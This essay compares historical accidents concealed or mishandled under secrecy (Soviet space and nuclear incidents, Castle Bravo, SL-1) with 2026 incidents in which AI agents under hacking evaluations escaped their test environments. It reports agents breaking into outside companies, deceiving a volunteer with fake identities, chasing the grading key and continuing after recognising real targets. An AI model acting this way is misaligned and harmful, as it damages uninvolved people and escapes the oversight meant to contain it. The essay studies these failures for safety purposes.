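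The Soviet government hid the cosmonaut trainee Valentin Bondarenko's death for 25 years. A fellow cosmonaut's book, published in 1977, included a character sketch of "young Valentin" with no hint that he had died. Émigrés published partly garbled versions of the story in 1982 and 1984, and the newspaper *Izvestia* named him in April 1986. Meanwhile, rumours spread in the West of a dozen or so secret deaths in space. James Oberg investigated them in the early 1970s and found no basis for any of them.

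Oberg argues that news of the earlier fire might have prevented the Apollo 1 fire in 1967. Both cabins contained material that burned fiercely in oxygen, and neither had a quick-release hatch or effective firefighting equipment.

In *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, Charles replies that NASA already had at least seven American oxygen-related fires to learn from, including one that killed two navy divers in 1965. Even the Apollo 1 fire did not prevent a similar one four days later, which killed two US Air Force technicians in a pure-oxygen chamber. He adds that NASA was slow to learn from Soviet accidents it did know about. Soviet crews began wearing pressure suits for launch and landing after three cosmonauts died in 1971 because their Soyuz 11 capsule lost its air, but Shuttle crews were still flying without them when Challenger broke up in 1986.

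Charles's argument is stronger, but Bondarenko's death could have taught NASA something new. Everyone had escaped the fires in the American tests of spacecraft atmospheres. The navy divers died at 8.6 times normal air pressure, which made their accident easy for spacecraft engineers to dismiss. Bondarenko burned behind a hatch that the chamber's own pressure kept shut, much as the Apollo 1 crew later did. Knowing this might have led NASA to improve the hatch, even if it had kept the oxygen. But NASA had also dismissed a fire in its own Apollo equipment nine months before the Apollo 1 fire, so it might not have paid more attention to a Soviet one.

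Oberg's stronger example is the first spacewalk, which Alexei Leonov made from Voskhod 2 in March 1965. Leonov had so much trouble moving outside the spacecraft that he nearly died, but Soviet officials and cosmonauts described the work as effortless. Oberg says that NASA therefore underestimated the difficulty and nearly lost an astronaut in the same way in mid-1966. Even here, secrecy was probably not the only cause, because Edward White's American spacewalk in June 1965 had gone fairly smoothly, which could also have misled NASA.

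### The Nedelin rocket explosion

Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted to launch the new R-16 missile by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. The original target was July 1961, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*.

RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs the accident from documents and eyewitness accounts. On 23 October, technicians filled the missile with propellants that ignite on contact with each other, although they had no procedure for draining them. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong seals and let propellant into the first stage's pipes. After that, the missile could stand fuelled for no more than two days. The commander of the test range later said that his team had proposed draining it anyway, but their superiors refused. Technicians began repairs with the tanks full.

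The next day, after tests, staff left a sequencing switch in its post-launch position. The switch turned on the missile's systems in order. When someone moved it back to zero, it passed the setting that opened a valve in the second-stage engine. This would have been harmless with the onboard batteries off, but technicians had already switched them on and burst the seals that kept the second stage's propellants away from the engine. The engine fired about half an hour before the planned launch, and its flame burst the full tank directly below. About 250 people were near the missile, and Nedelin had been sitting within 20 metres of it.

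The official casualty list gives 74 people killed on the pad and 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured died later, and searchers found two more bodies outside the site, for a total of 92. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* says the exact number is unknown and gives a range of 60 to 150. The top of that range exceeds the official total of dead and injured combined, which is 125, but the official figures may be incomplete. RussianSpaceWeb reports that 84 soldiers and officers were buried in a mass grave, while the official total includes only 74 military dead.

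Soviet newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the other victims' families to tell the same story. An Italian news agency reported a rocket explosion that December, and the CIA had identified the missile by October 1965. The former Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev mentioned the disaster in memoirs published in the United States in 1970, according to Encyclopedia Astronautica. The Soviet public did not get a detailed account until 1989.

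Soviet engineers learned what had gone wrong despite the secrecy. A government commission arrived the next morning. It blamed the design of the control system, which allowed the valve to open during preparations, and criticised managers for overconfidence. It also found that resetting the switch before turning on the batteries would have prevented the fire. The commission recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations and better safety measures. It wanted testing to resume in November, but the first R-16 did not fly until February 1961.

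Secrecy hampered people at the site. Officials at first refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned the survivors, and doctors had to ask several times. By one account, an engineer carrying the only draft of the missile's electrical diagram could not get onto the pad before the explosion. It is unclear whether either obstacle led to any deaths.

*The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) attributes the accident mainly to poor safety management, rooted in cultural and political values. The chain of command supports this view. Safety rules required all non-essential staff to leave before fuelling, but the officers who should have enforced the rules were subordinates of Nedelin, who had stayed.

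Secrecy towards the public can also make it easier for politicians to overrule engineers. Victor Yevsikov, an engineer who helped develop the Soyuz heat shield and later emigrated, recalled that all four preliminary launches before Vladimir Komarov's fatal flight in 1967 had failed. In one, the parachute lines burned. Managers knew the spacecraft was not ready, but the Communist Party ordered the launch. The public had not heard about the failures, so it could not object. However, publicity does not guarantee caution, since NASA launched Challenger in public view.

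### Repeated accidents at Mayak

The 2000 edition of the review by McLaughlin and colleagues added 19 Russian criticality accidents and one in Japan. Almost no other information was available about the Russian accidents, the earliest of which happened in 1953. The American and Russian authors reconstructed them from original notes and interviews, including evening sessions of three or four hours when Russian specialists visited Los Alamos.

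Western engineers had known very little about these accidents. *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Thompson and Beckerley, 1964), a standard reference, lists one Soviet criticality accident, from before 1955, with most of its details marked unknown. McLaughlin and colleagues describe ten such accidents that had happened by the end of 1963.

Seven of the Russian accidents happened at the Mayak plutonium works between 1953 and 1968, and they killed five people within weeks. In the first, on 15 March 1953, two operators transferred plutonium solution into a vessel that was empty according to the log but held five litres of unrecorded solution. They expected the vessel to contain 624 grams of plutonium after the transfer, but it contained about 848. Investigators later estimated that it would go critical at about 825 grams, so it would not have done so if the log had been correct.

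The solution foamed and became hot. Neither operator had any training in criticality, so they did not recognise the chain reaction. They reported nothing and carried on with their shift. Managers began investigating only after one of the men fell ill two days later, and he survived but lost both legs.

Operators at Mayak still had no such training in April 1957, when uranium that had built up in another vessel went critical. Two months earlier, staff had replaced thorough cleaning with a simple acid rinse. An operator saw material burst out of a connected vessel and gathered it up by hand. He died 12 days later, and five others had radiation sickness. Neglect may have mattered as much as secrecy, but four years after the first accident, operators had not been taught its most basic lesson.

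Mayak then set up an experiment to measure how much uranium solution its vessels could safely hold, because no directly applicable measurements were available in the Soviet Union. On 2 January 1958, the team decided to skip the slow procedure for draining the experimental vessel into small bottles. Three of them unbolted the vessel and lifted it to pour out the remaining solution. Their bodies reflected neutrons back into the solution, and moving the vessel changed the solution's shape. Together these effects pushed it past prompt critical. All three died within six days. A colleague standing nearby survived but later lost her sight.

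Secrecy between the United States and the Soviet Union may have contributed to these three deaths. The Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee had been doing critical experiments with uranium solutions since at least 1954. If the two countries had shared their measurements, Mayak might not have needed its own experiment.

American accident reports would have come too late to prevent Mayak's first three accidents, because the first process-plant accident in the United States happened at Oak Ridge in June 1958. Soviet reports, however, could have warned the Americans. Before the fatal chain reaction in a Los Alamos tank in December 1958, the laboratory was already planning to replace its large tanks with narrow pipes, from which more neutrons escape, but it had accepted a delay of six to eight months. After the death, staff installed the new equipment within about six weeks. News of the four deaths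 at Mayak might have led the laboratory to replace its tanks sooner, but the Oak Ridge accident, which irradiated eight people, had not led it to stop using them.

Knowing about an accident did not always prevent a similar one at the same plant. At a fuel-processing plant in Idaho in October 1959, compressed air started a siphon that carried uranium solution into a wide tank, where it went critical. Fifteen months later, a bubble of compressed air probably pushed solution into a wide section of another vessel, where it also went critical. Thick shielding protected the staff in 1959, and nobody received a large dose of radiation in either accident.

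Of the 22 process-plant accidents on record, 13 happened in the Soviet Union or Russia and seven in the United States. We can't compare the countries' accident rates without knowing how much material each handled, so these counts don't show whether secrecy made accidents more common.

The link between concealment and an accident is clearest at Mayak in December 1960. A processing vessel held 682 grams of plutonium, above its limit of 400 grams, and a shift engineer deliberately changed the log to show 400. The overloaded batch moved on through the plant, with more plutonium added, and went critical in another vessel. The building had a criticality alarm by then, and the only operator in the room left to report its first intermittent signals. Leaving may have saved his life. Mayak had therefore learned something from its earlier accidents despite official secrecy, but its staff could not work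 safely with a false record.

### Official statements after Castle Bravo

American officials also misled the public after the Castle Bravo bomb test. On 11 March 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission announced that 28 Americans and 236 islanders had been moved as a planned precaution during a routine test. It admitted that they had been exposed to some radioactivity but said that none had burns and all were well. In fact, the evacuation was an improvised response to an accident, and some islanders had already felt ill, though the burns may not yet have appeared. Later that month Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, said that the Japanese fishing boat Lucky Dragon must have been well inside the danger area. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, it was about 25 miles outside.

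Wellerstein thinks the commission might have kept the accident quiet for a while if it had affected only islanders. The boat's return to Japan made that impossible and forced the United States to release information about how far fallout could travel. Popular Mechanics reports that staff on Project 4.1, the medical study of the exposed islanders, had orders to discuss its findings only with people who had a "need to know".

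This secrecy did not lead to a repeat of the accident, because the people running the tests knew what had happened and enlarged the danger zone within weeks. Their earlier ignorance came from a failure to collect data, not from concealment. Test staff had mapped fallout downwind of many Nevada explosions since 1951, but at Pacific tests they generally measured it only upwind.

The islanders needed better information more than anyone else. The people of Rongelap returned home in 1957 and left again in 1985, after reports in Marshallese showed that the atoll was still contaminated.

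### A lesson nobody wrote down

Organisations can also lose lessons without any secrecy. Thompson and Beckerley call the SL-1 explosion of 1961 the third recorded accident caused by someone withdrawing a control rod by hand. The first was in December 1949, when an operator at Los Alamos lifted two rods at once.

The second happened at Argonne National Laboratory in June 1952. Staff pulled the central rod out of an experimental assembly by hand, which set off a burst of 1.2 × 10¹⁷ fissions. The burst ruined the plastic that held the uranium and irradiated four people. Two of them received about 1.2 gray, enough to cause radiation sickness.

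Argonne went on to design SL-1, in which lifting the central rod could again start a chain reaction. According to Thompson and Beckerley, Argonne repeated this flaw partly because nobody had "bothered to set down the lesson". The earlier accident had happened in Argonne's own laboratory, so Argonne could have learned from it without access to another country's secrets.

Publishing the lesson did not end such accidents. Thompson and Beckerley's 1964 book has a table of accidents grouped by cause, with a category for rods withdrawn by hand or by other abnormal means. The rod-lifting accident at Mol in Belgium happened the following year.

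## Accidents during the testing of AI systems

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed accidents in which models being tested for hacking ability broke into computers belonging to companies that had no part in the tests. Nobody has attributed any deaths to these incidents. The known harm was to data, accounts and computers, and most of it affected outsiders, as with the Morris worm.

The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by acting on computers, not just answering in text. Developers measure an agent's hacking skill before release to decide what safeguards the public version needs. To see its full ability, they turn off safeguards that would normally block an attack, so the agent is less restrained in the test than in routine use.

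| Who ran or commissioned the test | When | How the accident came to light | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI made the link about nine days after the break-in | Hugging Face and a few accounts elsewhere |
| Anthropic (four accidents) | One in January, the others from April | Anthropic searched its test records in July and August | Three organisations in the first three cases, others in the fourth |
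| Google | May | Press report in September | Three companies |
| Meta | Date not public | Meta confirmed it on 5 August | One unnamed company |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | The institute's own security alert | Software developers, with no lasting harm found |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, played a smaller part. This was a testing accident for both models, because OpenAI was evaluating them at the time.

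Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and reported it to the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published afterwards on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the system was its own.

The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials, and the company had to rebuild the affected machines. It found no tampering with its public models and software. This limited the damage considerably, since altered files could have spread to many other users. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets. They also got into four accounts on other services and parts of OpenAI's research systems.

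OpenAI had warnings before the alert that exposed the accident. In late May, about seven weeks before that alert, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. In early July, agents caused a fault in an internal service. Security staff made repairs and the tests resumed, but the leaders handling the problem did not know the significance of what the internal team had seen in May.

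OpenAI also had a monitoring system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running during these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The missing safeguards seem to have made a large difference. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that surround its models in the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI measured this itself, and on only one kind of test, but the result suggests that the evaluation was far more dangerous than ordinary use of the same models.

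### A contractor shared by three developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began this check on 23 July and had found three accidents by the next day. It notified the organisations concerned on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything.

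In August, Anthropic found a fourth accident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then searched roughly 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

In all four cases, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers during the hour or so it was available. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems but stopped when it recognised that they were real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

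Irregular, the testing company that had built the environments for Anthropic, was also running the tests in which Meta's and Google's models broke into other companies. It told Reuters that the Meta accident came from the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also cites a report that Meta's model altered that company's internal systems.

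*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers and apparently took no data. The accident happened in May, but Google confirmed it only after a newspaper report in September. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticises Google for keeping quiet for months.

One contractor was involved in many of the accidents, so the failures were less independent than they appear from the list of developers. At least two developers relied on the same faulty set-up, much as the emergency precautions for Apollo 1 all depended on one safety rating.

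### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an accident while comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. It had given the AI agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

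In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. On 28 July, three days after the activity began, a security alert led staff to the agents, and the staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm from the activity but said that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided.

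AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The FAA's guidance on rockets deals with the same problem by giving earlier flights less weight after a large upgrade.

AISI's ten runs out of 122 come to about one in 12. Anthropic's first three accidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because every AISI run had internet access and AISI counted some less serious actions. But Anthropic's figures show that a very small risk per run can produce several accidents within months when a developer runs more than 100,000 tests.

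Tasks that seem impossible probably raise the risk of an accident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the accident. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed, so tasks that seem impossible can't be the whole explanation.

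### Neglected engineering or an unsolved problem

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the Hugging Face accident on OpenAI's "sidelining very basic engineering practices". She thinks those practices would have prevented it entirely. She also thinks talk of models going rogue helps OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful. The law professor Klonick (2026) similarly argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the company's first announcement was also an advertisement.

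AI developers had long expected an accident like this, according to Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre on technology policy at Georgetown University. She writes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that even the best scientists and engineers do not yet know how to prevent such accidents.

The developers' own accounts are good evidence for Khlaaf's view. OpenAI left its monitoring off and resumed testing after warnings. Anthropic concedes that its accidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit...*, quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who was surprised that the companies were not watching such tests in real time.

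The models' behaviour once they were outside supports Toner's view. In July, Anthropic said its accidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, which means an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user. It withdrew that judgement in September. Its investigators had edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw during its accident and restarted the model from points in the record. Stronger signs that the outside systems were real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the same computer output came from a real system when they saw it without the earlier context.

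Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. The research model that stopped may have done so by chance, since it usually continued when investigators reran it. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 accident, two newer models still took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

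Khlaaf is right that a company can gain from blaming a powerful model, but AISI has no model to sell and reported similar behaviour. The two explanations can also both be true. A properly sealed test environment would have prevented Anthropic's accidents whatever caused the models' behaviour, just as a mechanical stop on the control rod would have prevented the SL-1 accident. Toner's claim that nobody knows how to prevent such accidents is therefore more convincing about the models' behaviour than about the break-ins.

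However, better engineering may not be enough as models improve. Anthropic's agents used a connection that someone had left open, but OpenAI's got past barriers that the company had tested. Some safeguards also rely on the reasoning of the model they check. Anthropic found that its new system for reviewing models' reasoning after a test would have missed the Mythos 5 accident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled that system too. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

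### Disclosure and the law

Toner pointed out in July that no policy then in force for managing the risks of the most capable AI models would have required anyone to tell the public or the government about the Hugging Face accident. People learned of it because two companies chose to disclose it. She recommended regular tests of the best models that companies use internally, and eventually incident-reporting rules like those in other industries.

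The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced that month, would not have closed this gap. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their models and to report certain serious events, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the reporting duty excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft was dated 13 July, before either company's disclosure. In August, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose.

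On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". California has no law written for AI testing accidents, so it is relying on its rules against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, and any profits from the practices it calls unlawful.

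Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is correct, the published cases are a poor guide to how often such accidents happen. California still has to prove its claims. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem every major developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

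### What the companies changed

OpenAI called the accident a "warning shot" and shut down the research model. It also paused some training of its latest models intended for release, and the largest such run it had planned was still on hold in late August. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and has access to tools during training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

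In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its hacking tests and some higher-risk training while it added more layers. Outside testers must now check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and watch the run as it happens. They must also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access, because the latter may be false.

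Both companies also brought in METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of three investigators who spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so their inquiry is much less informative about the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for at least eight weeks and covers records from outside the period of its accidents.

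## What these accidents imply for the view that AI failures surface gradually

In 2026, AI models broke into outside computers while developers were still testing what the models could do and nobody was relying on them. This fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation, in their April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI's faults will appear first in small, low-stakes uses.

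### The argument and its premises

Their case rests on four premises, which they state at different points in the essay:

1. Organisations give an AI system a consequential role only after it has worked reliably in less critical ones.
2. A badly flawed system fails in those lesser roles.
3. The harm from accidents falls mainly on the places that allowed them.
4. Companies, markets and regulators then correct the fault.

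Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it before it controlled anything important. They see this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology, not as luck.

The third premise comes from their discussion of arms races. A country that lets companies use AI carelessly will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself, so it has little reason to race other countries to the lowest standard. They support the fourth premise with the example of self-driving cars. Waymo had the strongest safety record of the four companies they compare and became the market leader, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

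### Harm without a role

The first premise describes adoption fairly well, since airlines and drug regulators demand a track record before they rely on something new. But a technology can also harm people who have not adopted it. Fallout from a hydrogen bomb test harmed the people of Rongelap, and OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, which had given them no role.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point two months before that break-in. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they note that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Their argument about deliberate misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, not on slow adoption. By the same reasoning, slow adoption does not delay the harm an agent can do if it gets out of a test.

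A system can also be dangerous in a limited role. Uber was not yet trusting its software to drive without a human operator on board, but the test car was on a public road. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that Uber's poor safety culture later hurt the company commercially, but this happened after the car had killed Elaine Herzberg.

### Flaws that pass the early trials

The second premise is often true. Nearly half of new rockets fail on their first flight, usually without hurting anyone, and their builders seem to repair many of the faults. The premise is false when the trial itself is the disaster, as at Bikini, or when the trial differs from what comes later in a way nobody has noticed. For example, monkeys given TGN1412 were unharmed because their immune cells differ from ours.

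The 2025 essay gives an AI example of such a difference. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. This failure did surface in use, as the theory predicts, but the earlier trials had not caught it, and the tool's role was not minor.

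Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss agents that learn to maximise a single score over a long period. These agents often score points without doing what their designers wanted. In a boat-racing game, for example, one circled the same targets instead of finishing the course. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that such agents will be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world settings.

The Hugging Face accident counts against that prediction. The agents attacked the company to find out how the evaluation graded them, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) themselves describe in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), a round-up on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes David Spies, who blames the test's design because it accepted only one way of breaking into each system but did not tell the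 agents which one. An agent that could see two ways in had to guess or find the answer key. The agents pursued a score by means nobody intended and were effective enough to get into another company's systems.

### Who bears the cost

Narayanan and Kapoor, who leave military AI out of their analysis, think AI accidents should remind people of nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. They argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because people living near a station would suffer from an accident. The resulting public backlash severely limited the industry in many countries.

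Some of the earlier accidents fit this premise. The deaths at Los Alamos, SL-1 and the Apollo 1 launch pad all occurred within a few metres of the failure. But the premise fails for fallout, the 1977 influenza strain and the Morris worm. It does not fully hold even for nuclear power, since Chernobyl's fallout crossed national borders.

In 2026 most of the known harm fell on companies that had no part in the tests. Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) accepts that the episode was "error-correcting", because people detected, contained and disclosed the attack. It adds that somebody other than OpenAI bore the harm, and that nobody warned Hugging Face during the attack.

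This weakens the fourth premise too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past races to the bottom on safety, in industries such as mining, meatpacking and early aviation, happened because companies could make others bear the harm. If test accidents mainly hurt outsiders, AI developers have the same weak incentive to prevent them until the law makes developers liable. Narayanan and Kapoor now say that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, which is consistent with their earlier reasoning and would partly correct the weak incentive.

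Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, instead likens the accidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. This fits the hacking tests better than the nuclear power comparison does, because developers were deliberately studying a dangerous ability with the usual safeguards off. But it may exaggerate what has happened so far. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that AI agents have broken out of a test and broken into other systems, but treats full escape as hypothetical.

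### Warnings before the accidents

The record is kinder to the general idea that failures start small. In each case below, something went wrong on a smaller scale first.

| Accident | Earlier warning | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Fuel channel failure at Leningrad | Ten years |
| SL-1 | Boron strips bending away from the fuel | 17 months |
| Apollo 1 | Fire in Apollo equipment during an uncrewed test | Nine months |
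| Harry Daghlian's death | Oversized burst in the Dragon apparatus | Six months |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's agents reaching the internet | About seven weeks |

*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on modelling AI risks, similarly describes loss of control as an unfolding process more than a single decisive moment. But only the Leningrad failure happened in routine use. The other four happened during development, where only insiders could see them, and in all five cases the people in charge carried on while the danger remained.

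It is easy to judge those people unfairly, because the table includes only warnings that came before a serious accident, and staff must have seen many other oddities that led to nothing. For the same reason, these intervals are unreliable for predicting how much warning there will be before the next accident.

The intervals still help to judge who could have acted in time. After the earlier accidents, the fastest new law took 11 months, while Los Alamos could ban assembly by hand at once. With seven weeks' notice, only OpenAI could have corrected the fault. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on the developer, at least when a system is changing quickly.

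### Narayanan and Kapoor's replies

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor address the objection that an AI system might behave well during tests and cause harm once it has gained enough power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. They regard it as an important engineering problem that developers should work on both before and throughout deployment. They note that developers can inspect a model's internals and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

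This reply relies heavily on the development phase, during which OpenAI had left its monitoring system off. Correcting the fault also carries a risk. Astral Codex Ten quotes Beth Barnes of METR praising OpenAI for not training its models against signs of misbehaviour in their written reasoning. Such training might teach a model to hide its intentions instead of changing them, in which case the developer would see fewer warnings even though the model was no safer.

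Another reply is that the main defences should lie outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies and governments to protect important systems better, limit what each AI system can reach, and give defenders good AI tools. They warned in 2025 that if developers made models refuse all work related to hacking, defenders would lose a tool that attackers could build for themselves.

Hugging Face ran into this problem when the leading American models refused to help it analyse the attack. It used GLM-5.2 instead, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Alexander points out that GLM-5.2 only went through the records afterwards and never identified the culprit. The episode supports the essay's warning about refusals, but the outside defences failed, since the agents achieved their goal.

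Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in September 2026. In the original essay, they said that AI's benefits and risks both arise mainly from deployment. They now write that they gave too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

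They recommend putting additional money into control, which limits what a model can do whatever its aims are, rather than alignment, which tries to give it the right aims. They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face accident, but more capable agents will need better ones. These substantial concessions do not change the forecast of slow adoption, but nobody can now use it as a reason to expect safe development.

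Kapoor and Narayanan also think the accidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became obvious and widely known while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. That describes the known cases fairly, but investigators can study only the cases they find, so the known cases can't show how often an agent hides its traces successfully. Anthropic's accident of January 2026 went unnoticed until August, apparently because nobody had looked.

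Alexander makes a related objection to people who took comfort from how little damage the Hugging Face attack did. He compares the attack to the first cloud of a hurricane. If that cloud brings only light rain, people learn that the hurricane is real, but they still judge its strength from what they already know about hurricanes. He thinks the attack showed that AI agents would attack outsiders, and that the likely damage depends on how capable later agents become. He expects such incidents to give people "a few extra chances", but to stop once an AI is intelligent enough to avoid giving warnings.

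### What NASA learned from Apollo 1

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use the Apollo 1 fire to argue that AI developers are badly placed to learn from accidents. NASA's engineers understood every component of their machine, so they could trace the probable causes of the fire and rebuild the capsule. The programme also survived the fire, and six of the seven crews that NASA later sent to land on the Moon succeeded.

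Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't do the same because training produces a model whose inner workings nobody designed. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside.

The comparison overstates the success of NASA's investigation. NASA never identified the fault that started the fire, only the conditions that made it deadly, which it then changed. The supplement's main text says that the engineers worked out exactly what had gone wrong, although a footnote refers to probable causes. Sealing an AI test environment also changes the conditions that make a failure dangerous, and it can be done without understanding the model. But unlike a fire, an AI agent can search for a way past a safeguard, and OpenAI's agents got past barriers that the company had tested.

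NASA's understanding was also not enough to prevent the deaths. Its engineers knew the equipment that burned in April 1966 and still put a crew in a capsule with the same weakness. If people who understood their machine so well changed it only after a fatal accident, Yudkowsky and Soares have even more reason to be pessimistic about AI.

Anthropic investigated its 2026 accidents better than Yudkowsky and Soares's description of AI developers would suggest. Its staff reran the model with altered evidence and found a habit of reasoning that had let the model continue. They did not trace this habit to anything inside the model, and newer models still took harmful actions in simulations of one accident, though less often. This is close to the pattern Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which bad behaviour becomes less common but persists.

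They also doubt that harm will grow in proportion to ability. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence, they write, does not destroy a tenth of the planet. The critical experiments at Los Alamos also had a threshold beyond which the danger rose suddenly. The physicists could predict that threshold from their neutron counts, yet two of them died in accidents during the experiments. AI developers have no accepted measurement that would show how close a model is to escaping human control.

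Yudkowsky and Soares were too pessimistic about the public reaction. They predicted in August 2025 that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, it would not be news. But the Hugging Face break-in was news around the world. OpenAI paused some training, California sued, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development.

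Their prediction that people would fit a warning to their existing plans has held up better. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia responded to the break-in by launching an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open AI tools for security. Platformer sees it mostly as a lobbying effort.

### Accidents that build institutions

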